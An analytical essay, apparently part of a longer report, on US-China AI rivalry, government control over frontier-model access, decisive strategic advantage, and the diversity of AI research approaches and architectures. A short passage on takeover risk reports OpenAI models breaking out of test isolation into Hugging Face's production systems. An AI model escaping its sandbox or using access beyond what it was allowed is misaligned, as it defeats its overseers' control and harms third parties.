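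Kazakhstan's membership of both may not last. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes American signals that it may become impossible to belong to both. Kazakhstan is also unusual in having critical minerals and cheap electricity that both powers want. A country without such assets would have less to bargain with.

### One, two or many centres

Kazakhstan's position suggests that rivalry limits what either power can demand. An example with invented values shows when this should hold. If a country values a year's use of the best American model at 100, the best Chinese model at 80, and an older open model it has already downloaded at 60, the United States can demand at most 20, in money or policy, which is the difference between its model and the next best one available.

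| Who supplies frontier models | Next best option | Most the United States can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 60 | 40 |
| The United States and China as rivals | 80 | 20 |
| The same, plus a third centre worth 70 | 80 | 20 |
| The same, plus a third centre worth 90 | 90 | 10 |
| The United States and China acting together | 60 | 40 (shared with China) |
| The same, plus a third centre worth 70 | 70 | 30 (shared with China) |

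China's presence halves what the United States can demand of another country, even though China's model is worse. Adding a third centre of frontier AI, weaker than both, makes no difference while the two compete. It helps only if they collude or both cut the country off, so it serves mostly as insurance.

Exclusivity undermines the benefit of having two suppliers. If the country joins the American bloc, gives up Chinese models and cannot easily go back, its next best option falls from 80 to 60 and the American limit rises from 20 to 40, as if there were no Chinese supplier. The country also loses any benefit from using the two together. Pressure to choose sides is a particular problem of having two suppliers. With one, nobody would ask the country to choose, and with ten similar ones, it could refuse nine that demanded exclusivity and use the tenth.

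In this model, the suppliers' power also depends heavily on the frontier premium. If the downloaded AI model were worth 95, no supplier could demand more than 5, however few suppliers there were. If it were worth only 10, two suppliers could do great harm by withdrawing at the same time, even if they normally competed fiercely.

### Governments or firms

In one evening in June 2026, the US government's directive overrode Anthropic's decision to give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, which the company had announced shortly before. Until then, Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use the model, and it was reasonable to think that companies held most of this power. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) concludes that the government will now decide whether a model is too dangerous. Tech Policy Press describes a de facto licensing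 regime in which American officials decide which models go to the public and which only to approved users.

The companies still have a great deal of influence within those limits. They make most of the decisions that the US government could veto, including what to build, when to offer it, what to charge for it and how it behaves. Officials also depend on them for expertise. An Amazon report prompted the directive, and Anthropic's own engineers built the filter that helped end it. Anthropic returned to the market after less than three weeks, partly by offering the government closer cooperation.

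That veto is becoming routine. An executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI, so officials adapt export controls and similar tools case by case. Even a good contract with OpenAI or Anthropic does not guarantee a foreign government access, because it cannot bind the US government. Customers who lost access in June usually had no contractual remedy.

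The Chinese government, too, could override companies that want foreign users. Beijing is considering limits that would conflict with Chinese companies' strategy of winning those users through open weights.

### If one project pulls far ahead

So far this has been a matter of leverage, where other countries pay, comply or do without. A more extreme argument holds that the first project to automate AI research could gain decisive power over every state. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The argument needs five premises:

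1. AI takes over nearly all the work of AI research.
2. Progress then becomes much faster and stays fast for long enough to matter.
3. Rivals cannot catch up by copying the leader, stealing its models or automating their own research.
4. The leader can turn better AI into military and economic dominance before other states respond.
5. The people in charge of the project can control the AI and are willing to use it in this way.

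Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly it gets harder. Suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that its ability doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of ability then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, but if *r* is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration dies out. Nobody knows the value of *r* for future systems. The time it takes to run experiments on chips also limits the speed of research. If a fifth of research time goes to waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, research can become at most five times as fast, however capable the AI is.

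Even if AI progress sped up only fivefold, a follower still seven months behind would trail by as much progress as took 35 months at the old pace. If the leader accelerated further, the gap would grow.

Fast progress alone does not give one project power over everyone. If others can copy that progress or automate their own research soon afterwards, several countries end up with very strong AI. The argument therefore depends largely on the premise that rivals cannot catch up. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe similar conditions in a scenario they call "Chokepoint World", in which large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, developers learn to prevent distillation and protect their secrets, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Even then, they predict a world of "AI haves and have-nots", which is well short of one state ruling the others.

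To dominate other countries, the leader must also be able to turn better AI into physical power. New weapons require factories and materials, and a state with nuclear weapons can threaten retaliation even if its AI is mediocre. Cyberattacks are the most likely shortcut because they need little besides computing power. The best closed models now complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in six or seven of ten attempts, according to the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. But Woodward and Rogoyski also find that AI attacks so far exploit familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates, and do not break into well-protected systems. Disabling a nuclear deterrent would be much harder than the attacks seen so far.

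Control over the AI is uncertain too. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, when OpenAI believed it had isolated them for testing. If a project cannot control its strongest systems, pulling ahead could endanger everyone, including the country that hosts it. Even if the project keeps control, the power might belong to a president or a few executives rather than the whole country, so that country's citizens would also have reason to worry.

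A second centre offers some protection against this outcome, but only if it is close enough behind to respond in time. It could also be dangerous, since a rival that expected to lose everything would have a strong motive to cut corners or attack first. A third centre several years behind would hardly matter, because a decent but weaker alternative would do little against a project with a decisive lead, even if it protects a country against an ordinary cut-off.

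## Why might fewer developing countries mean fewer approaches?

Fewer developers may try fewer ideas, so concentration could slow or misdirect the technology. Suppose no one has solved a problem, such as getting a model to indicate reliably when it lacks the information to answer, and each approach has a 20 percent chance of working. Two independent approaches would both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that at least one works is 36 percent.

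| Developers | Each tries its own approach | All try the same approach | Approaches differ but share an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 40% |

Ten developers with one approach do no better than one developer. In the last column, which is probably closer to real life, all the approaches rest on an assumption that has a 40 percent chance of being right, and each works half the time if the assumption is right. However many developers join, the chance of success never passes 40 percent. One outsider who rejects the assumption would raise that limit to 46 percent, even with only a 10 percent chance of success.

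Something similar happens when AI models work in teams. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a limit on how much a team gains from extra members when their answers are correlated. Mixing models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral raised that limit. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team built from a single model scored zero on at least one of nine optimisation tasks, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. Those three models are all American, so this kind of variety does not require several countries. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a varied team gains only if it is good enough at picking out the best answer. Picking out the best answer is easy for a mathematical proof but much harder for a question about religion or politics.

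The number of countries matters if developers in the same country are more alike than developers in different countries. Companies in the same country often hire from the same universities, raise money from the same investors and answer to the same regulators. Ten companies in California may therefore pursue far fewer than ten independent approaches. But research papers, web data and chips cross borders, so a company in Paris may not be very independent of them either.

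### Two sellers on a line

Competitors also have reasons to imitate each other. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops selling the same product on a street, with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. A shop that moves towards its rival keeps the customers behind it and wins some of those in between, so the two end up side by side. On a one-kilometre street, customers walk 250 metres on average if both shops are in the middle, compared with 125 metres if there is a shop a quarter of the way from each end.

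Distance can stand for any quality on which products differ. Hotelling applied the idea to the sweetness of cider and the platforms of American political parties, and concluded that buyers face "an excessive sameness". For AI, the line might run from very cautious models to very permissive ones, or from office work in English to farming advice in Hausa. More sellers would not necessarily make products more varied. Hotelling expected a third shop to settle beside one of the first two, although customers would walk least if the three spread out evenly. Sellers have less reason to move towards the middle if distant customers buy less, but he thought products would still be too similar.

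Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the argument fails. When the shops are close together, either can win every customer by cutting its price slightly, so prices never settle. The paper then changed one assumption, letting the cost of a trip rise with the square of the distance. With that change, prices settle no matter where the shops are, and each shop earns more by moving away from its rival. If each shop is a distance *a* from its own end of a street of length 1, both charge *c*(1 − 2*a*), where *c* measures the cost of travel. The price is zero when they meet in the middle, *c*/2 at the quarter points and *c* at the ends.

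The shops therefore move to opposite ends, where customers walk 250 metres on average, the same as when both shops were in the middle. Competition can make products too different as well as too similar.

Which result fits AI depends largely on how developers compete. Many people use chatbots for free, and developers aim for high scores on the same public tests. These conditions favour crowding. Businesses that pay by use can compare prices, which gives a weaker developer reason to offer something different. Chinese companies' open weights and their interest in industrial AI look like examples of this. However, both models concern finished products, and two similar assistants could still come from very different research.

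### Neglected alternatives

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) that markets invest too little in technologies that will become useful only later. In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012), Kortum illustrates the argument by asking why electric cars were not already better. A company that improved the petrol engine could sell the improvement at once, while one that improved the electric car had to wait for buyers, and by then a rival would probably have built something better on the same discovery. Society gains from both steps, but the first company earns nothing from the second.

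In Acemoglu's simplest example, a researcher divides one unit of time between the technology now in use and an alternative that may replace it in the next period. Suppose the alternative has an even chance of taking over, each advance raises quality by half, and the chance of an advance is the square root of the time spent on it. With these invented numbers, Acemoglu's formulas give the following shares of time for the alternative:

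| Chance that someone else improves on an advance before the next period | Share that earns the researcher most | Share that benefits society most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 80% | under 1% | 14% |

As rivals get faster, a researcher has less reason to work on an alternative to the current technology, even as that alternative becomes more valuable to society. This is worrying for AI, where a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months. But the argument assumes that later inventors owe earlier ones nothing. It also assumes that some alternative has a real chance of taking over, because otherwise concentrating on the current technology wastes nothing.

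Acemoglu's partial remedy is a more varied set of researchers. People with unusual skills, or who are unusually optimistic about an alternative technology, may work on it even though it is not the most profitable choice. A company would want to redirect them, so Acemoglu sees a possible case for universities and independent non-profit laboratories. But growth could slow if too many researchers abandoned the technology in use. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu still considers private companies and scientists best placed to experiment, but argues that the market can steer them in the wrong direction.

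### Methods that suit the chips

The available equipment can also determine which ideas look promising. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were very slow at the networks' central operation, multiplying large tables of numbers. The programming languages then popular in AI suited a rival approach based on explicit logical rules. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, originally designed for video games and animation. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same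 task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Neural networks are now the dominant approach, and chip designers build for them. In 2020 a new generation of chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers preferred to build for methods they expected to last. Unusual methods can run poorly as a result. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the type of neural network behind most leading language models. Chips that suit transformers could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage step by step instead of writing it one word at a time.

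Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends designing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Hooker thinks such work needs sustained public and private funding, because new materials can take 10 to 20 years to come into use.

If Hooker is right, the number of countries matters less than the number of kinds of chip. Ten national developers that all bought from Nvidia would face the same pressures. American export controls may even have accidentally increased the variety of approaches by pushing Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips. The effect is probably modest, since Huawei, like Nvidia, designs its AI chips to multiply large tables of numbers.

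### When everyone uses the same tool

Even if a shared AI model is better than each of the tools it replaces, its users may make worse decisions as a group. Computer scientists call reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one poor. Every ranking puts a good candidate first, but sometimes wrongly puts the other good candidate last. An algorithm makes this mistake 20 percent of the time and a human recruiter 30 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that chooses second gets the poor candidate 20 percent of the time. If each firm has its own recruiter, the second firm's recruiter errs 30 percent of the time, but in half of those cases the candidate wrongly ranked last has already been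 hired, so the error does no harm. The second firm then gets the poor candidate only 15 percent of the time.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a more general result about two firms that hire in random order. Each firm chooses between a private evaluator and a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. The algorithm helps the firm that hires first, but when both use it, the second firm hires without an independent evaluation.

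The known losses are mostly small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4 percent of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The harm arises when the algorithm is only slightly better than the evaluators, and in some versions of the model there is none. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, under fairly broad conditions, firms acting in their own interest get at least half of the best possible total. They find this reassuring, although it still allows losses of up to half.

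The same reasoning could apply to ministries, banks or research funders that all consult one American model. If the model undervalues a certain kind of project, all of them may reject such projects. Two models from different countries would help only if they made different mistakes.

### Diversity against ability

A much-quoted theorem by Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, seems to offer stronger support for variety. The paper first describes a simulation in which each of 2,000 points on a circle had a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver searched for high values using its own three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11 points ahead, and stopped when none led to a higher value. The next solver then started from that point. Groups of ten random solvers reached an average value of 94.53, compared with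 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

Their theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that for every answer short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better than all the rest. It concludes that a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers, if the best are picked from a large enough pool.

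The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem has almost no content. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) illustrates her objection with a die, each roll of which picks one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption succeed together. The best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The first group's advantage therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions. Thompson also found that the theorem as stated is false, because it needs the further assumption that no two answers have the same value.

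Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefit of randomness, because groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute depends on how to measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but accepts that randomness matters to the result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when it does.

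The simulation is weak evidence for funding a new AI developer. In a representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so randomly chosen solvers were nearly as able as the best ones. The gap between a frontier developer and one several years behind is much larger. The simulation does illustrate that skilled people who think alike tend to get stuck in the same places.

### Why more developers might not help

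A rich company can try several approaches at once. If Google funds ten truly independent teams, it has the same 89 percent chance of success as ten separate companies. Dividing the money among more organisations can even lower the chance of success. Suppose one well-funded project has a 20 percent chance, and a government splits the same budget among three. The three together do better only if each has more than about a 7 percent chance. When testing an idea takes one very large training run, a project with a third of the budget may have much less than a third of the original chance.

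*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture, in which many users share the same tools, is less harmful than its critics suppose, although Raghavan helped to write the original monoculture model. If the number of jobs is fixed, for instance, a shared hiring algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as many different algorithms would. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms of equal quality bring in more information than one, and that a single algorithm may favour familiar kinds of candidate over promising unknowns. But they argue that the owner of one system could combine many algorithms inside it and do at least as well as separate owners would.

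According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but standard training often fails to produce that variety unless someone aims for it. It is unclear whether this is practical, and a company may not want to do it. Teams within a company also share a budget and a chief executive, who may cancel the strangest project first when chips are scarce.

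Small developers have strong reasons to copy, because a company with money for one serious attempt will usually choose a method that already works. A large laboratory can afford a few failures. If this pattern holds, breaking up a large laboratory could reduce the number of methods that anyone tries.

Convergence may also mean that developers have found the best method. Boeing and Airbus make airliners of much the same shape because the same physics constrains both. There is a good case that neural networks are the best method for AI. In 2020 Hooker compared reliance on ever larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon", but developers kept enlarging them and the models became far more capable, which is good evidence that the method works. It is weaker evidence of how a neglected method would have performed with the same money and suitable chips, and Hooker concedes that such comparisons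 are hard to make. The failure of neural networks in the 1980s also looked like evidence against them at the time.

### What a third centre would add

The theories give different predictions for a third centre of frontier AI, for example in Europe or India.

| Theory | What a third centre would add | When it would add little |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | A rise from 36 to 49 percent in the example | It copies an existing approach |
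| Hotelling | Another product close to the existing ones | In most cases |
| d'Aspremont and colleagues | Probably a product for customers whom the others serve badly | Developers compete little on price |
| Acemoglu | More work on alternatives, if its funders can wait or hold unusual beliefs | It needs quick profits |
| Hooker | New methods, if it also develops different chips | It buys the same chips as everyone else |
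| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Fewer shared mistakes among users | Users all choose the most accurate model |
| Hong and Page | Progress where the others are stuck | It is much less capable |

In the first row, the United States and China count as one approach each. If their developers already pursue several independent approaches, a newcomer adds less to the chance of success. An eleventh approach, for example, would raise it by only two percentage points.

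Under Acemoglu's model, a third commercial rival could also reduce the diversity of approaches, because each advance would be more likely to be overtaken and every company would have less reason to work on distant alternatives. A public laboratory with long-term funding would weaken that incentive less.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model suggests that each user may prefer the best AI system available, even if everyone would benefit from some users choosing a slightly weaker but independent one. The third centre would then need either a product that is better for some purposes or customers, perhaps public agencies, that value independence for its own sake.

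A newcomer would have to be both capable and different to bring most of these benefits, and the two goals conflict. The cheapest way to catch up is to imitate the leaders, but a developer that did so would add almost nothing to the range of ideas. One that tried a different approach would probably spend years behind the frontier, and its funders would have to accept a high chance of failure.

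## Do American and Chinese developers use the same technical approaches?

American and Chinese developers mostly build variants of the same architecture, the transformer, and their approaches differ mainly in degree. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 and finds them surprisingly similar in structure.

| Choice | American developers | Chinese developers | Kind or degree? | Larger than differences within a country? |
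|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformers, often with a few large "experts" | Transformers, often with many small experts | Degree | No |
| Scaling | Ever larger models and budgets | The same, with far less compute | Degree | In budget, yes; in method, no |
| Reinforcement learning | Standard after pre-training | Standard after pre-training | Hardly any difference | No |
| Efficiency | Important | Central | Degree | Probably |
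| Release | Best models closed | Best models mostly open-weight | Close to kind | Yes |
| Aim | General intelligence | Wide industrial use, above all for officials | Degree | Not among the leading developers |

American companies reveal little about how their closed models work, so the technical comparison is based mainly on open-weight models. The closed models could be more unusual than they appear.

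### Architecture, scale and training

ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* finds that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model contains multiple networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can store a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters for every token. The details differ somewhat by country. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have hundreds of small experts, while the American models Llama 4, Grok 2.5 and gpt-oss have a few large ones.

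Chinese companies also differ from each other. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, three of every four layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 keep a fixed-size running summary of the text, while the rest draw on individual tokens. DeepSeek's models draw on compressed records of earlier tokens. In this respect, Qwen3.5 differs from DeepSeek's models at least as much as they differ from a typical American open model.

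Scaling follows the same pattern. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers building ever larger models despite American restrictions. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that three of them are taking different approaches. Moonshot, which had relied more on distillation and reinforcement learning, invested in a much larger pre-training run for Kimi K3. Zhipu kept the same base model and spent more on post-training. DeepSeek concentrates on efficient infrastructure and wants to design its own chips.

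American and Chinese developers' approaches are most similar in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes training separate specialists this way in fields such as mathematics and programming, then teaching a single model to imitate them all. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), says that its post-training contains "no algorithmic innovation". The improvements came from more and better training tasks.

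### Release and purpose

American and Chinese developers differ most clearly in whether they publish their models' weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten main open-weight releases from January and February 2026, of which eight were Chinese, one was American and one was Canadian. But Google, OpenAI and Nvidia publish some open models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. The difference could disappear if Beijing restricts releases or Chinese companies find they can earn more by selling access.

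Open release adds variety by letting outsiders modify a model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 modified versions made by outsiders. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the best of several hundred test scores will be high partly by luck.

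The difference in purpose is easier to see among officials than among developers. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general intelligence, and American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots. China's advantage in robotics is mainly in production. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

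The amount of computing behind claims of industrial AI use can be small. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that 34 model factories, which the government selected in November, use AI in more than 70 percent of their applications and process over 300 million tokens a day. That averages about nine million tokens per factory per day, or roughly nine prompts of the one-million-token length that DeepSeek's latest model can read.

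### How scarce chips encouraged efficient design

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The links between chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided splitting each layer's calculations across several chips during training because that requires constant traffic over the slowed links.

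DeepSeek also changed how its model chooses experts. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which are spread across eight servers, and traffic between servers is about four times slower than traffic within one. A token whose experts were all on different servers would need eight slow transfers, so DeepSeek limits each token to experts on at most four servers, halving that maximum. The same limit would also help on unrestricted chips, where links within a server would be even faster relative to those between servers, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls than it looks.

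V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1, which has no experts and uses all of its 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also has no experts, takes 394 billion. Chip limits applied to Alibaba too, so they did not lead every Chinese company to adopt the same design at the same time.

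DeepSeek then turned to attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Normally the model stores a record of every token it has read. To produce the next token, it compares a kind of search query with all of those records and blends the information from the ones that match best. With a million tokens of text, each new token requires a million comparisons in every attention layer. V4's "compressed sparse attention" reduces the work in four steps:

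1. The model merges each small group of neighbouring records into one, using weights it learned in training. If the groups contain four tokens, a million records become 250,000.
2. A small, cheap "indexer" gives each merged record a rough score for its relevance to the current token.
3. The model keeps only the highest-scoring records, perhaps 1,000 of them, and applies full attention to those.
4. It also looks at the most recent tokens without compression, because nearby words usually matter most.

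Other layers merge each block of 128 tokens into one record and use all of the records, about 7,800 for a million tokens. This gives the model a rough view of the whole text alongside the more detailed view of selected parts.

When processing a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for stored records. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, reduces memory use further, partly by sharing records between layers. Storing a million tokens would take about 516 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 and 70 in DeepSeek V3, but takes less than one in V4.1-Flash, not counting a small store for recent tokens. Compression loses some detail. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* points out that DeepSeek published no test isolating the effect of the new attention method, so better data and other changes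 may be hiding some loss of quality.

MiniMax followed a similar path. Its founder gave the new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. M4's attention mechanism uses only about 0.2 percent of the data, and the founder claims a 55-fold gain in efficiency in two months.

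Export controls may have caused this emphasis on efficiency. Jin and colleagues counted AI papers on compression, cheaper training and similar topics, and found that China's output rose relative to America's after the controls of October 2022. But they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research, so the gap could have widened even if neither country had changed its priorities. For example, if China had published 100 such papers and the United States 80, and China's total research then doubled while America's grew by half, the gap would have widened from 20 to 80 with the shares unchanged.

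The same study found that Chinese developers copied open language-model projects more often around four American policy announcements. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. But the study inferred each developer's country from the time of day, so it could have counted many Europeans as Chinese.

Better evidence comes from the engineers themselves, who name chips as a constraint. Chan also cites a shortage of capital, which would have encouraged thrift even without export controls. Limits on chips can also slow the search for efficient methods, since testing such methods takes compute, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes. DeepSeek, for example, tested its low-precision training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it in V3.

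Even so, these methods are the best evidence that a second centre adds variety. Developers with less hardware had a stronger reason to work on problems that richer ones could solve by buying more chips. They developed new kinds of transformer but no alternative to the transformer itself. American developers now care more about cost too. Xinhua reports that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cut the average cost of a task by about 60 percent compared with its predecessor, and that OpenAI lowered its price per token by 20 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

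### How quickly methods spread

Developers in each country pick up published ideas from the other within months.

| Method | First developer | Later user | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Muon, a faster training algorithm | Keller Jordan and colleagues (US), late 2024 | Moonshot, February 2025 | 2 to 4 months |
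| Gated DeltaNet, the running summary in Qwen3.5 | Nvidia and MIT, December 2024 | Alibaba, September 2025 | 9 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Allen Institute for AI (US), February 2025 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek V3's overall design | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Mistral (France), December 2025 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu, February 2026 | 5 months |

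These are selected examples, so they do not show that ideas generally travel faster to China. OpenAI did not publish its reasoning method in full, so DeepSeek had to work out its own. American companies with closed models may have adopted Chinese methods much sooner without saying so.

American and Chinese companies sometimes develop the same idea from earlier research. Google's open Gemma 4 model shared stored records between layers in April 2026, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did the same in September. Raschka traces the idea in Gemma to a 2024 paper, while DeepSeek credits a related design that researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University published that year.

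Because developers copy each other quickly, everyone benefits from a second centre's inventions, including countries with no frontier developer. The copying also makes the variety of approaches temporary. For example, Mistral's work became less independent when it followed DeepSeek's design.

### What research papers show

Frontier models are only a small part of AI research, and the field as a whole could be more varied than they are. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) examined this with papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. It used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together into several hundred topics, then measured how varied the topics were each year. One measure multiplies the shares of every pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. If research were split equally between two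 topics, the score would be 0.1 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.4 at a distance of 0.8.

By this measure and a simpler one based only on shares, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. In equal-sized samples, papers with authors at companies were less varied than other papers on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning (training large neural networks), graphics chips, recommendations and advertising, while universities did more work on medicine, ethics and older AI methods. But MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single institutions are very uncertain.

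Those findings predate ChatGPT, and later measurements mostly track who does the work, not how varied it is. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. If company research is still narrower, that shift would have reduced variety further, but this is hard to check because companies publish less than they used to.

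*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined whether research is splitting into national camps. It used about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and 1.2 million others that cite them, to count how often each pair of countries wrote papers together or cited each other. Large countries have more of every kind of link, so it compared these counts with random networks in which each country kept roughly its actual totals. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but papers with France made up 5 percent of Italy's international collaborations and 15 percent of Tunisia's.

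American and Chinese researchers worked together and cited each other less than their output would predict, and the shortfall grew from 2000 to 2021 even as the number of joint papers rose. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

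The study measures relationships between researchers, but two groups that rarely collaborate can still use the same methods, as DeepSeek and OpenAI do. The AI papers it covers also predate the 2022 chip controls. More recent data from Jin and colleagues show American and Chinese researchers mentioning Chinese open models at similar rates. Published papers and downloadable models seem to keep methods similar even as personal ties weaken.

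### Developers who try something else

A few well-known researchers think that predicting text is the wrong foundation for AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models, which learn how a situation changes over time. In the design LeCun favours, one network turns video into a compact description of what is happening, and another predicts how that description, rather than every pixel, will change. A robot can use these predictions to compare several actions and choose the one that should bring it closest to its goal. In 2025, LeCun's former team at Meta published a version trained on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data, but the model is a long way from competing with a frontier model on general work.

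LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, has the more radical aim of building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part would propose theories to account for what it observes, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system could also block another AI's proposed action if the chance of serious harm was too high. Bengio and colleagues set out this design in 2025 as a research plan and had not built a working system at frontier scale.

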